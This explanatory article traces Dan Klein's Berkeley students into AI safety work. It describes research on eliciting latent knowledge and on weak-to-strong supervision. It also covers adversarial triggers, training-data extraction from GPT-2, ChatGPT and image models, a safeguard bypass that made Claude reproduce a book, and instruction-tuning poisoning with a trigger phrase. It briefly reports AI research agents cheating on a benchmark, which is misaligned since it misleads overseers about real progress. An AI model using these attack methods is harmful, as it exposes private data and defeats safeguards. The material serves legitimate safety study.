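# Dan Klein's Berkeley NLP students and their path into AI safety research

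## Dan Klein's group and the record of who advised whom

Dan Klein leads a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Several of his doctoral students have gone on to work in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Collin Burns, Eric Wallace and Ruiqi Zhong are the clearest cases. Jacob Andreas, Daniel Fried, Charlie Snell and Kevin Yang have done work relevant to AI safety.

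Klein studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at Cornell, spent a year on linguistics at Oxford, and finished a doctorate at Stanford in 2004 under Christopher Manning. *Daniel Klein*, a profile from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, lists interests including parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence), machine translation, and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). It does not list safety, but the newest award it mentions dates from 2011, years before large language models were developed.

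### Language models and the trouble with supervising them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. To write, a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, often billions of them, so that the text that came next in the training data gets a higher probability.

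Between input and output, the model computes long lists of numbers at each layer, called activations or hidden states. Programmers don't decide what a given activation stands for, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

A model trained only to predict text will continue a passage in whatever way its training data makes likely, including with abuse. Yang's Berkeley thesis, *Controlling Long-Form Large Language Model Outputs* (2023), starts from the observation that such models often produce toxic or biased text, perhaps because they were trained on so much of it.

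The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by two points, it is about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

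RLHF rewards the answers raters prefer, which match the correct answers only when raters can tell what is correct. A person can judge a short poem at a glance, but not a proof or a ten-thousand-line program. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided.

### Seven students and their advisers

Klein was the only adviser to Andreas, Fried and Yang. In their CVs, Andreas dates his doctorate to 2013–2018 and Yang gives 2019 as his first year at Berkeley. Klein chaired the committee for Yang's thesis, which Yang completed in autumn 2023.

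Wallace had two advisers, Klein and the computer-security researcher Dawn Song. A biography from his student days by the computing association USENIX lists both, as does *Eric Wallace (OpenAI)*, the University of Pennsylvania's notice for a March 2026 talk. Zhong and Burns worked under Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who mainly studies AI safety.

Sources differ on who advised Snell. On an older version of his homepage, he described himself as a third-year student of Klein and Sergey Levine, a Berkeley specialist in reinforcement learning. On a later version, he named only Klein. Klein is also the only adviser listed for him in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) lab's graduate showcase (2026) and in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses. Levine probably co-advised him for part of the doctorate, though such lists sometimes omit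 an adviser. For Eve Fleisig, another of Klein's students, BAIR lists only Klein, while *Ph.D. Dissertations* also lists Rediet Abebe.

| Student | Time at Berkeley | Advisers | Related work before or outside the group | First and latest known posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Andreas | 2013–2018 | Klein | At MIT: why a model's answers can disagree with its internal representation of truth (2023) | Microsoft, 2018; MIT since 2019, now associate professor |
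| Daniel Fried | 2015–2021 | Klein | At Carnegie Mellon: test environments for AI agents that use websites (2024) | Postdoc, University of Washington; assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon, since 2022 |
| Kevin Yang | 2019–2023 | Klein | None known; his master's thesis at MIT was on molecules | Part-time at Meta's AI lab as a student; later posts unconfirmed |
| Eric Wallace | Still enrolled in November 2023 | Klein, Song | Memorisation of training data, with Nicholas Carlini and others (2023) | OpenAI, where he co-leads a team called Alignment Training |
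| Ruiqi Zhong | Publishing with Klein by 2021 | Klein, Steinhardt | Co-author of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against misuse (2025) | Research with Anthropic by January 2025; later posts unconfirmed |
| Collin Burns | Second-year student when his paper with Klein was new | Klein, Steinhardt | Tests of models' knowledge and mathematics, with Steinhardt (2021) | OpenAI; by 2025 publishing with Anthropic researchers |
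| Charlie Snell | About 2022–2026, after a Berkeley first degree | Klein; earlier also Levine | Limits of training a weak model to imitate a strong one, with Wallace, Levine and Song | Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools |

Burns, Wallace and Zhong, whose work is most clearly about safety, each had a second adviser from safety or security. The three students whom Klein advised alone worked mostly on language, either on how speakers and listeners understand each other or on how to steer what a model writes. Seven people are too few to prove much. The second advisers may have drawn students toward safety, but students who already cared about safety also had good reason to seek out Steinhardt or Song.

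Burns and Steinhardt coauthored two papers in 2021 without Klein, including the one that introduced MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The first paper with Klein on Burns's homepage, which lists selected work, is from 2023. So Burns seems to have reached this kind of research through Steinhardt, or at least to have met him first. The Org's *Eric Wallace*, a third-party career profile, lists Wallace at OpenAI from November 2023, while he was still a doctoral student, so his papers from that period may owe as much to OpenAI as to Berkeley.

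An adviser also doesn't co-author everything his students write. Snell's best-known paper, a 2024 study of letting models compute for longer before they answer, has three co-authors, none of them Klein. Andreas's curriculum vitae lists 106 conference and journal papers. Klein is a co-author of nineteen, only two of them from after 2019. His name usually comes last or near the end, as is customary for senior researchers in computer science, so its position doesn't show whether he proposed the whole idea or only read drafts and paid for the computers.

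Some of the ties were directly between students. Fried, Wallace, Zhong and Jessy Lin, another of Klein's doctoral students, all worked on the 2023 paper InCoder, which presents a model that writes and fills in computer code. Klein was not an author.

Little has surfaced about how the students describe Klein's mentoring. In his thesis, Yang thanks Klein, the group and his co-authors in a single sentence for "their invaluable help and advice". On his homepage, Snell lists Klein, Levine, Zhong, Steinhardt and Jason Eisner as researchers he was glad to learn from as an undergraduate. Thanking an adviser is nearly compulsory in a thesis, and neither remark is much evidence of what Klein taught or whether safety ever came up.

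Andreas's interview about his thesis on the podcast The Thesis Review is useful mainly for what he says about the research. He discussed "neuralese", the private code that neural networks develop when they learn to communicate with each other, and how translating it could make such systems easier to interpret. He had published on that problem with Klein and Anca Dragan in 2017. The group was therefore interested in what networks represent internally years before Burns arrived, though it then approached this as a question about language and communication.

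### Joint advising with Jacob Steinhardt

Co-advising, in which two professors supervise one doctoral student, is common in Klein's group. Klein has shared students with Song, Levine, Abebe and Dragan. His co-advising with Steinhardt matters most for safety because of Steinhardt's work. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI accidents into a list of research problems. He also runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds public tools for understanding AI systems, according to *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography from the AI safety non-profit LawZero. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a mentor page from the safety research training programme MATS, also lists interpretability, misalignment and the monitoring of AI systems among his subjects.

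At least four papers carry both professors' names, and the early ones are not about safety in any narrow sense. In 2021 Zhong and Snell, who had not yet begun his doctorate, tried to explain how attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words in its input, learns to focus on the important ones. The same year Zhong and Dhruba Ghosh compared larger and smaller models example by example, in a paper listed under *Ruiqi Zhong* in an index of NLP research. A larger model can have a better average score and still get wrong some questions that a smaller one gets right, which the average hides.

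The third paper, from 2022, appears in ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob*. Zhong, Snell, Klein and Steinhardt had a model describe in plain English how two collections of text differ. The paper presents this as a general tool for describing text, but it could be useful for safety, since a person could compare a model's output before and after a change in its training without reading all of it.

Only the fourth, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), by Burns, Haotian Ye, Klein and Steinhardt, directly addresses a central safety problem, whether one can read from a model's activations what it represents as true. Its method needs no labelled answers. Klein had worked on unsupervised learning for two decades and Steinhardt was concerned with honesty in AI, so the paper plausibly combines their interests, though we can't tell from the author list who contributed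 what.

Klein and Steinhardt may have an older link through Percy Liang. Steinhardt took his doctorate at Stanford under Liang, according to LawZero. Liang had been a doctoral student at Berkeley, by the usual account under both Michael Jordan and Klein. If that account is right, Steinhardt is Klein's academic grandchild. Such lineages explain rather little, because students do not have to get an interest in safety from their advisors, and Klein's early work shows no sign of such an interest.

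In 2026 Klein's and Steinhardt's students were still writing about different subjects. Alexander Pan, whom Steinhardt advised alone, wrote a thesis called *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*. According to *Ph.D. Dissertations*, Klein's students that year wrote about moving computation from training to the moment of use (Snell), agents that collaborate with people (Lin, co-advised by Dragan) and designing models for varied populations (Fleisig, co-advised by Abebe).

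### The rest of the group's work

A sample of eleven papers that Klein co-wrote in 2023 gives a rough idea of how his work was divided among topics. Two concern safety in the narrow sense. One is the paper on latent knowledge. The other, by Alexander Wan, Wallace, Sheng Shen and Klein, studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to make a model misbehave. Three concern the people who label data for AI systems or the groups those systems harm. The other six range from search engines for half-remembered books and films to the reconstruction of ancestral word forms, a problem in historical linguistics. Seven of the eleven are in an index kept by IIT Gandhinagar, an Indian university.

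The research on labelling is the work closest to AI safety. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein started from the fact that a majority vote can be wrong about a subjective question. If most raters find a remark harmless but the few who belong to the group it targets do not, the vote discards the judgement that matters most. In a 2025 paper listed under *Dan Klein* in the index of NLP research, Fleisig and colleagues tested common ways of filtering out careless raters and found that these methods distort the spread of opinion in the data. RLHF also relies on raters' choices, so a reward model can inherit both faults. Whether this work counts as safety research depends partly on the definition, because it deals with whose preferences a model should follow, while much of the safety literature is about whether a model can be made to follow anyone's.

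Yang spent much of his doctorate on story generation. In *Long-form Story Generation and Evaluation*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe DOC, a system for generating stories of several thousand words. One part expands a short outline into a detailed one, and another keeps the draft close to the detailed outline. In the thesis, Yang reports that readers comparing passages from 20 stories found DOC's plots substantially more coherent than those of his earlier system. He also describes a crossword solver that came first at a 2021 American tournament, ahead of 1,100 top human players.

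More recent papers deal with how models behave, individually and in groups. dblp's *Dan Klein* lists two such preprints from 2025, one on why systems built from several language models fail and another on whether a model that sees enough coin flips updates its beliefs as probability theory requires. Researchers could study either question without a safety motive, though a safety researcher could use both papers.

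Most of the earlier alumni kept working on language. Petrov's thesis, *Coarse-to-Fine Natural Language Processing* (2009), describes a method that begins with a crude analysis and refines it in stages. Petrov then went to Google. John DeNero worked on statistical translation, training systems on many sentences that people had already translated (VideoLectures, *John DeNero*). Two of the recent graduates are taking academic posts. Nicholas Tomlin, whose interests include models that learn from limited data, is due to become an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and Fleisig is moving to a postdoctoral post at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

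## Experiments on what a model knows: Collin Burns and Jacob Andreas

A language model can give a false answer even when its activations hold enough information to give the right one. For example, a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. Burns's main Berkeley paper looks for latent knowledge in the activations instead of the answers. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about a question, whether or not its answer agrees.

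Burns had earlier helped to introduce MMLU and, in 2021, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Researchers can score a model on such tests because somebody already knows the answers. Burns then began to study what researchers could do when nobody knows the answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs yes-or-no questions but not their answers. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". Exactly one text in this contrast pair is true. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.

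The activations also differ simply because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. If this normalization works, the main difference left within a pair should be that one text is true and the other false.

Next comes the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ stands for the normalized activations, θ for the weights, b for the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The researchers treat p as the probability that the text is true. With p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text, training looks for weights that make the sum of two losses as small as possible:

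consistency loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))²

confidence loss = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency loss is high when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the confidence loss is high when neither is close to 0. Suppose p+ is 0.9 and p− is 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that always output 0.5 would have no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always output 0 would have a consistency loss of 1 and no confidence loss. To get a single probability of "yes", the researchers average p+ and 1 − p−, which gives 0.85 in the first example.

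Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues described a way to choose without labels, but in their evaluation they tried both readings on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. A CCS probe therefore could not score below 50%, which inflates results close to chance, though one binary choice can't explain a high score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still uses labelled training examples to make this choice for CCS.

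The 2022 experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, whether one sentence followed from another, and which ending suited a story. The researchers wrote roughly nine versions of the prompt for each dataset. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, which researchers call zero-shot prompting, gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a calibration step that made the two answers equally frequent. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the labelled probe. CCS beat calibrated prompting by almost 13 points on the model T5 but was 2 points worse on RoBERTa. The labelled probe's accuracy is an imperfect upper limit, because the probe can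 learn from the labels what the task requires as well as what the model represents.

Another test bears more directly on honesty. The researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping the model would continue the pattern. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the activations still held the right answer. But the wrong examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence is limited to one model and one kind of misleading prompt.

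### Burns's case for doing without labels

Burns expected RLHF to break down once future models give answers that people can't judge. A method that never uses human judgement has no obvious reason to fail at that point. He argued that its success on questions people can check is therefore some evidence that it will also work on questions they can't.

He also had reasons to expect that a model would represent truth. A true passage usually continues with more true statements, so keeping track of truth helps a model predict text. Researchers had found that networks often represent useful properties, such as whether a passage's sentiment is positive or negative, as simple directions in their activations. Truth also has logical structure, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

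Burns regarded CCS as a prototype, not a tool ready for use, and claimed less for the results than some readers did. He said the paper did not show that current models have beliefs in a strong sense, or that future models will represent truth in such a simple form. It also did not show that CCS could recover knowledge that no human has, detect when a model was actively deceiving people, or separate what a model represents as true from what it predicts a human would say.

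He had a plan for separating the model's view from the human one. He guessed that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could find them all and choose among them. On a question that no human can answer, a feature for "what a person would say" should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should give a confident answer.

### The critique from Google DeepMind

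A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) criticized both the method and the plan in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve a perfect CCS loss. For example, a probe could give p+ = 1 and p− = 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and p+ = 0 and p− = 1 whenever it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

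The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The experiments show that both can happen. In one, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Every unsupervised method they tried fell to chance accuracy at telling whether a review was positive. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

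Real reviews are unlikely to end in random words, so the researchers also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then tracked Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In a subtler version, the researchers described Alice in the prompt as someone who always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism, but they didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given, although other unsupervised methods mostly didn't. The researchers cautioned that in the first Alice experiment, a probe might represent her opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

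They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without using logical consistency. The two methods agreed much more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS's success comes mostly from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency loss, which undercuts the original explanation of why it works.

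The critics doubted that truth-like features would be few, as Burns hoped, because a model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Burns commented on drafts of the critique. Safety researchers came to think his paper had shown that an approach many had considered hopeless could make some progress, but they did not see plain CCS as a promising way to pursue it.

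### Weak-to-strong generalization

By the end of 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, on a team working on "superalignment", the problem of controlling models much more capable than people. He returned to human judgement, but asked how much a model could learn from a poor judge. Nobody can yet test people supervising a superhuman model, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

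They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

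If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Results were worst for training reward models, where students recovered about 10% of it. This task is the closest to how developers align models, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

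One remedy was an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. As with CCS, the researchers assume that the model already represents the right answer and try to bring it out rather than teach it.

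Student models trained for too long began to copy their supervisors' errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. It also warns against training too long on weak labels.

The OpenAI team acknowledged that the analogy with human supervisors has gaps, and two of them make the experiment easier than the real problem. A future model will have read a great deal of human writing, so it may imitate human errors much more easily than the student models imitated a small model's errors. The student models had also seen people perform similar tasks in their training text, whereas a model learning a superhuman skill would have no such examples.

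### Labels from the model itself

Burns later moved to Anthropic, where he co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* with fourteen others (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025). They dropped the supervisor altogether and had a model label its own training data through a procedure called internal coherence maximization (ICM).

ICM looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. For every example, the program hides the label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and measures the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Labelling everything "true" could score well, so the program subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps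 changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

The labels worked almost as well as correct ones on two tasks and better than crowdworkers' labels on a third. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
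| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 53.0 | 65.5, from crowdworkers |

The comparison with CCS is uneven, because CCS trains only a small probe while ICM retrains the model. Still, 53% on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, not from people.

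ICM can only bring out concepts that already stand out to the model. The researchers showed this with an arbitrary task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) theorizes that such methods work because the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model, so coherence guards against overfitting. This explains why the method finds a concept natural to the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the concept is truth.

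The DeepMind critics' worry about features that stand out more than truth therefore applies here too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under conditions closer to real use: CCS, PCA, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, and probes trained on easy labelled questions. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for odd punctuation. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

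Real data also tend to be lopsided. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples, and CCS did poorly at telling the two apart when 99% or more of its training examples were harmless. But on maths solutions, CCS did as well or better when every training example was wrong, which surprised the researchers. The methods were about as confident on political value statements, which have no factual answer, as on arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues point out that developers would use such methods where they have no answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed.

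In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents work on the weak-to-strong problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two people first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat dataset, where their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods combined both lines of Burns's work and reached 0.93. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model, used the weak supervisor's labels to decide which end of the probe meant "true", and gave more weight to examples where the probe and the labels agreed.

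The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and some found ways to cheat. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths but only 0.47 on code. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems brought no statistically significant gain. The agents made fast progress on the benchmark, but their methods have yet to prove useful for training a commercial model.

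Burns did not co-author that study. In April 2026 he was briefly the appointee to head the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. As of July 2026, his homepage named no current employer.

### Jacob Andreas: from neuralese to automated interpretability

Andreas had worked on a related problem five years before CCS. *Translating Neuralese*, his 2017 paper with Dragan and Klein, proposed a way to translate the messages AI agents send each other, which are lists of numbers, into words without a bilingual dictionary. In this method, a message and a phrase count as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same belief about what the speaker sees.

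Suppose an agent must tell its partner which of two colours is the target, and it sends a certain message mostly when the target is pale green. People playing the same game tend to say "light green" in those situations, so that phrase becomes the translation. The researchers tested this on colours, pictures of birds and a simple driving game, and players lost little by communicating through the translations. The method needs no correct translations to learn from, just as CCS needs no labels, but it needs records of people playing the game.

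In AI safety, "neuralese" now usually means reasoning that a model carries out in its activations instead of in readable text. The 2017 paper was about messages between agents. The worry is similar in both cases because people can't read the code, but the shared word alone doesn't show that the later debate took it from Andreas.

In 2023 Kevin Liu, Andreas and two colleagues at MIT studied a gap that had interested Burns. They asked why probes of a model's activations often judge statements more accurately than the model's own answers do. Some people had taken this as a sign that models lie. They found that much of the advantage came from probes being better calibrated on questions where the model was uncertain, so a disagreement between a probe and an answer is not enough to show deception.

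The group has also tried to automate interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do. MAIA, a system it presented in 2024, gives a vision-and-language model tools for experimenting on another network. To find out what a unit in an image classifier responds to, MAIA can generate pictures, edit them and measure how the unit's activation changes. Its descriptions were about as good as human experts'. In 2025 Andreas, Steinhardt and others trained language models to describe their own internal workings. A model usually explained itself better than a different model could, even a more capable one. But the training examples came from existing interpretability tools, so the explanations may repeat those tools' mistakes.

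## Attacks on language models and the defences that followed: Eric Wallace and Daniel Fried

Eric Wallace mostly tests models from the outside, by looking for inputs that make them fail. He started before he came to Berkeley. In 2019, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit lab, he worked on what he and his co-authors called universal adversarial triggers.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked for short strings of words that cause the same error when added to any text. Most attacks at the time altered a single text to fool a model about that text. Their program started with arbitrary words and repeatedly replaced them, using the model's internals to estimate which replacements would best produce the chosen error. Three nonsense words cut one model's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2%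 to 29.1%. Another string made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write racist text after harmless input.

Finding a trigger requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can use the finished trigger, and triggers found on one model often worked on others. They also helped to diagnose models. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding the word "nobody" made a model label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions. The model had learned a shortcut from biases in its training data. The method's weakness as an attack was that the triggers read as gibberish, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can catch them.

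### Recovering a model's training text

Training-data extraction means recovering passages of a model's training text by querying it. Training rewards good predictions, so a model that had memorized its training text would get a perfect score. A model can memorize a few passages word for word even if its average error is almost as low on new text as on its training text. Many researchers believed that large models memorized very little because this difference in average error was small, only about 10% for GPT-2.

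Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, went looking for such passages in GPT-2. They had it write 600,000 samples and then had to work out which ones came from memory. Their starting point was perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For a passage the model has memorized, the perplexity is close to 1.

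Simple or repetitive text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one sentence repeated many times, also has a low perplexity. The researchers therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of how predictable the same text was, such as its perplexity under a smaller version of GPT-2 or its size after ordinary file compression. A compression program can greatly shorten a repeated sentence but not a random serial number. If the serial number still has a low perplexity under GPT-2, it was probably in the model's training data.

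The team used three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it, and took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations. They searched the web for these 1,800 candidates, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They confirmed that 604, about a third, were memorised from the training data, and for the best combination the share was 67%. Much of the text was harmless, such as news and software licences, but 16 samples contained private individuals' contact details. Some strings came from a single document that repeated them. In one test with web links, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest reproduced none without extra hints.

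According to the paper, Carlini, Song and four others proposed the question, while Wallace ran early experiments and helped check the candidates by hand. Klein is not an author.

Wallace and Carlini then worked with others on image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions. The program starts from random noise, so the same caption normally gives a different picture each time. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy of a training image. They found 94 near-copies with a strict numerical test, and 109 after inspecting pictures by eye. Google's larger Imagen copied 23 of the 1,000 images they tried.

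These captions belonged to the images that occurred most often in the training data, so the counts don't measure how often an ordinary prompt produces a copy. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that attacks like these also depended on outside help, such as known captions or access to the training images. Removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious remedy, and Wallace co-wrote a 2022 paper on doing this for text, but it doesn't always prevent copying. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) still found copying in newer systems, including some whose developers had removed duplicates.

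ChatGPT at first looked much safer than GPT-2. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including Wallace, tried the usual extraction methods on it in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Only 0.02% of its output belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more, compared with about 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model without the chat training. The researchers then found a prompt that made ChatGPT drop its chat style and sometimes reproduce training text. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including personal details of dozens of people. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they checked the passages against nine terabytes of web text.

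Training the model to be a polite assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The prompt did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. But other models could also reproduce memorized text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4%. Across the eleven books they tried that were still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

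A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured both on three open models whose training data they could search. They compared prompts that contain no training text with an attack that gives the model the start of a training document. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% under attack. With no prompt, however, the models copied about as much as under attack, or more, in three of four comparisons. Most of that text was licences, code and templates.

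Researchers can also overcount memorization. Repeating a passage that is already in the prompt isn't evidence of memorization, and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticizes studies that made versions of this mistake. It recommends running the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized a text, because a different prompt might work. According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), even further training on new data can bring out text that a model memorized earlier.

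### Two papers with Klein

Klein co-authored two papers with Wallace on how outsiders can influence a model, one through its training text and the other through the text it processes while answering.

Developers teach language models to follow requests by training them on many examples of tasks and answers, a process called instruction tuning. Some of these examples come from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied what a malicious contributor could achieve. They tried to make a model judge any text that mentions "James Bond" to be positive, using the phrase as a harmless stand-in for a politician or a product.

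They trained open models on ten datasets, with about 500 examples from each, and spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of them. In the cruder version of the attack, these were negative texts labelled as positive. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, such as spotting insults and hate speech, that had no poisoned training examples. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) misclassified nearly 100% of the negative texts that mentioned James Bond. Their accuracy on other texts stayed the same, so normal tests would not reveal the attack. The attack could also work with correctly labelled examples, which a person checking the data would probably let through.

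Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the 770-million-parameter model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes this result as worrying for a field that keeps building bigger models. But the 100 examples were about 2% of the training set, and an outsider might struggle to poison that large a share of a big company's data.

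The defences helped only moderately. The researchers could remove many poisoned examples by discarding those the model fit least well, but this also removed good data. Smaller models and shorter training also reduced the damage, but lowered accuracy somewhat. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a newer defence in which the developer also uses poisoning.

The method in the other paper requires no access to the training data. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and real web pages arguing for each answer. Their main set for Meta's Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to rely only on these, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings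 in which the model gives the answer that the paragraph supports.

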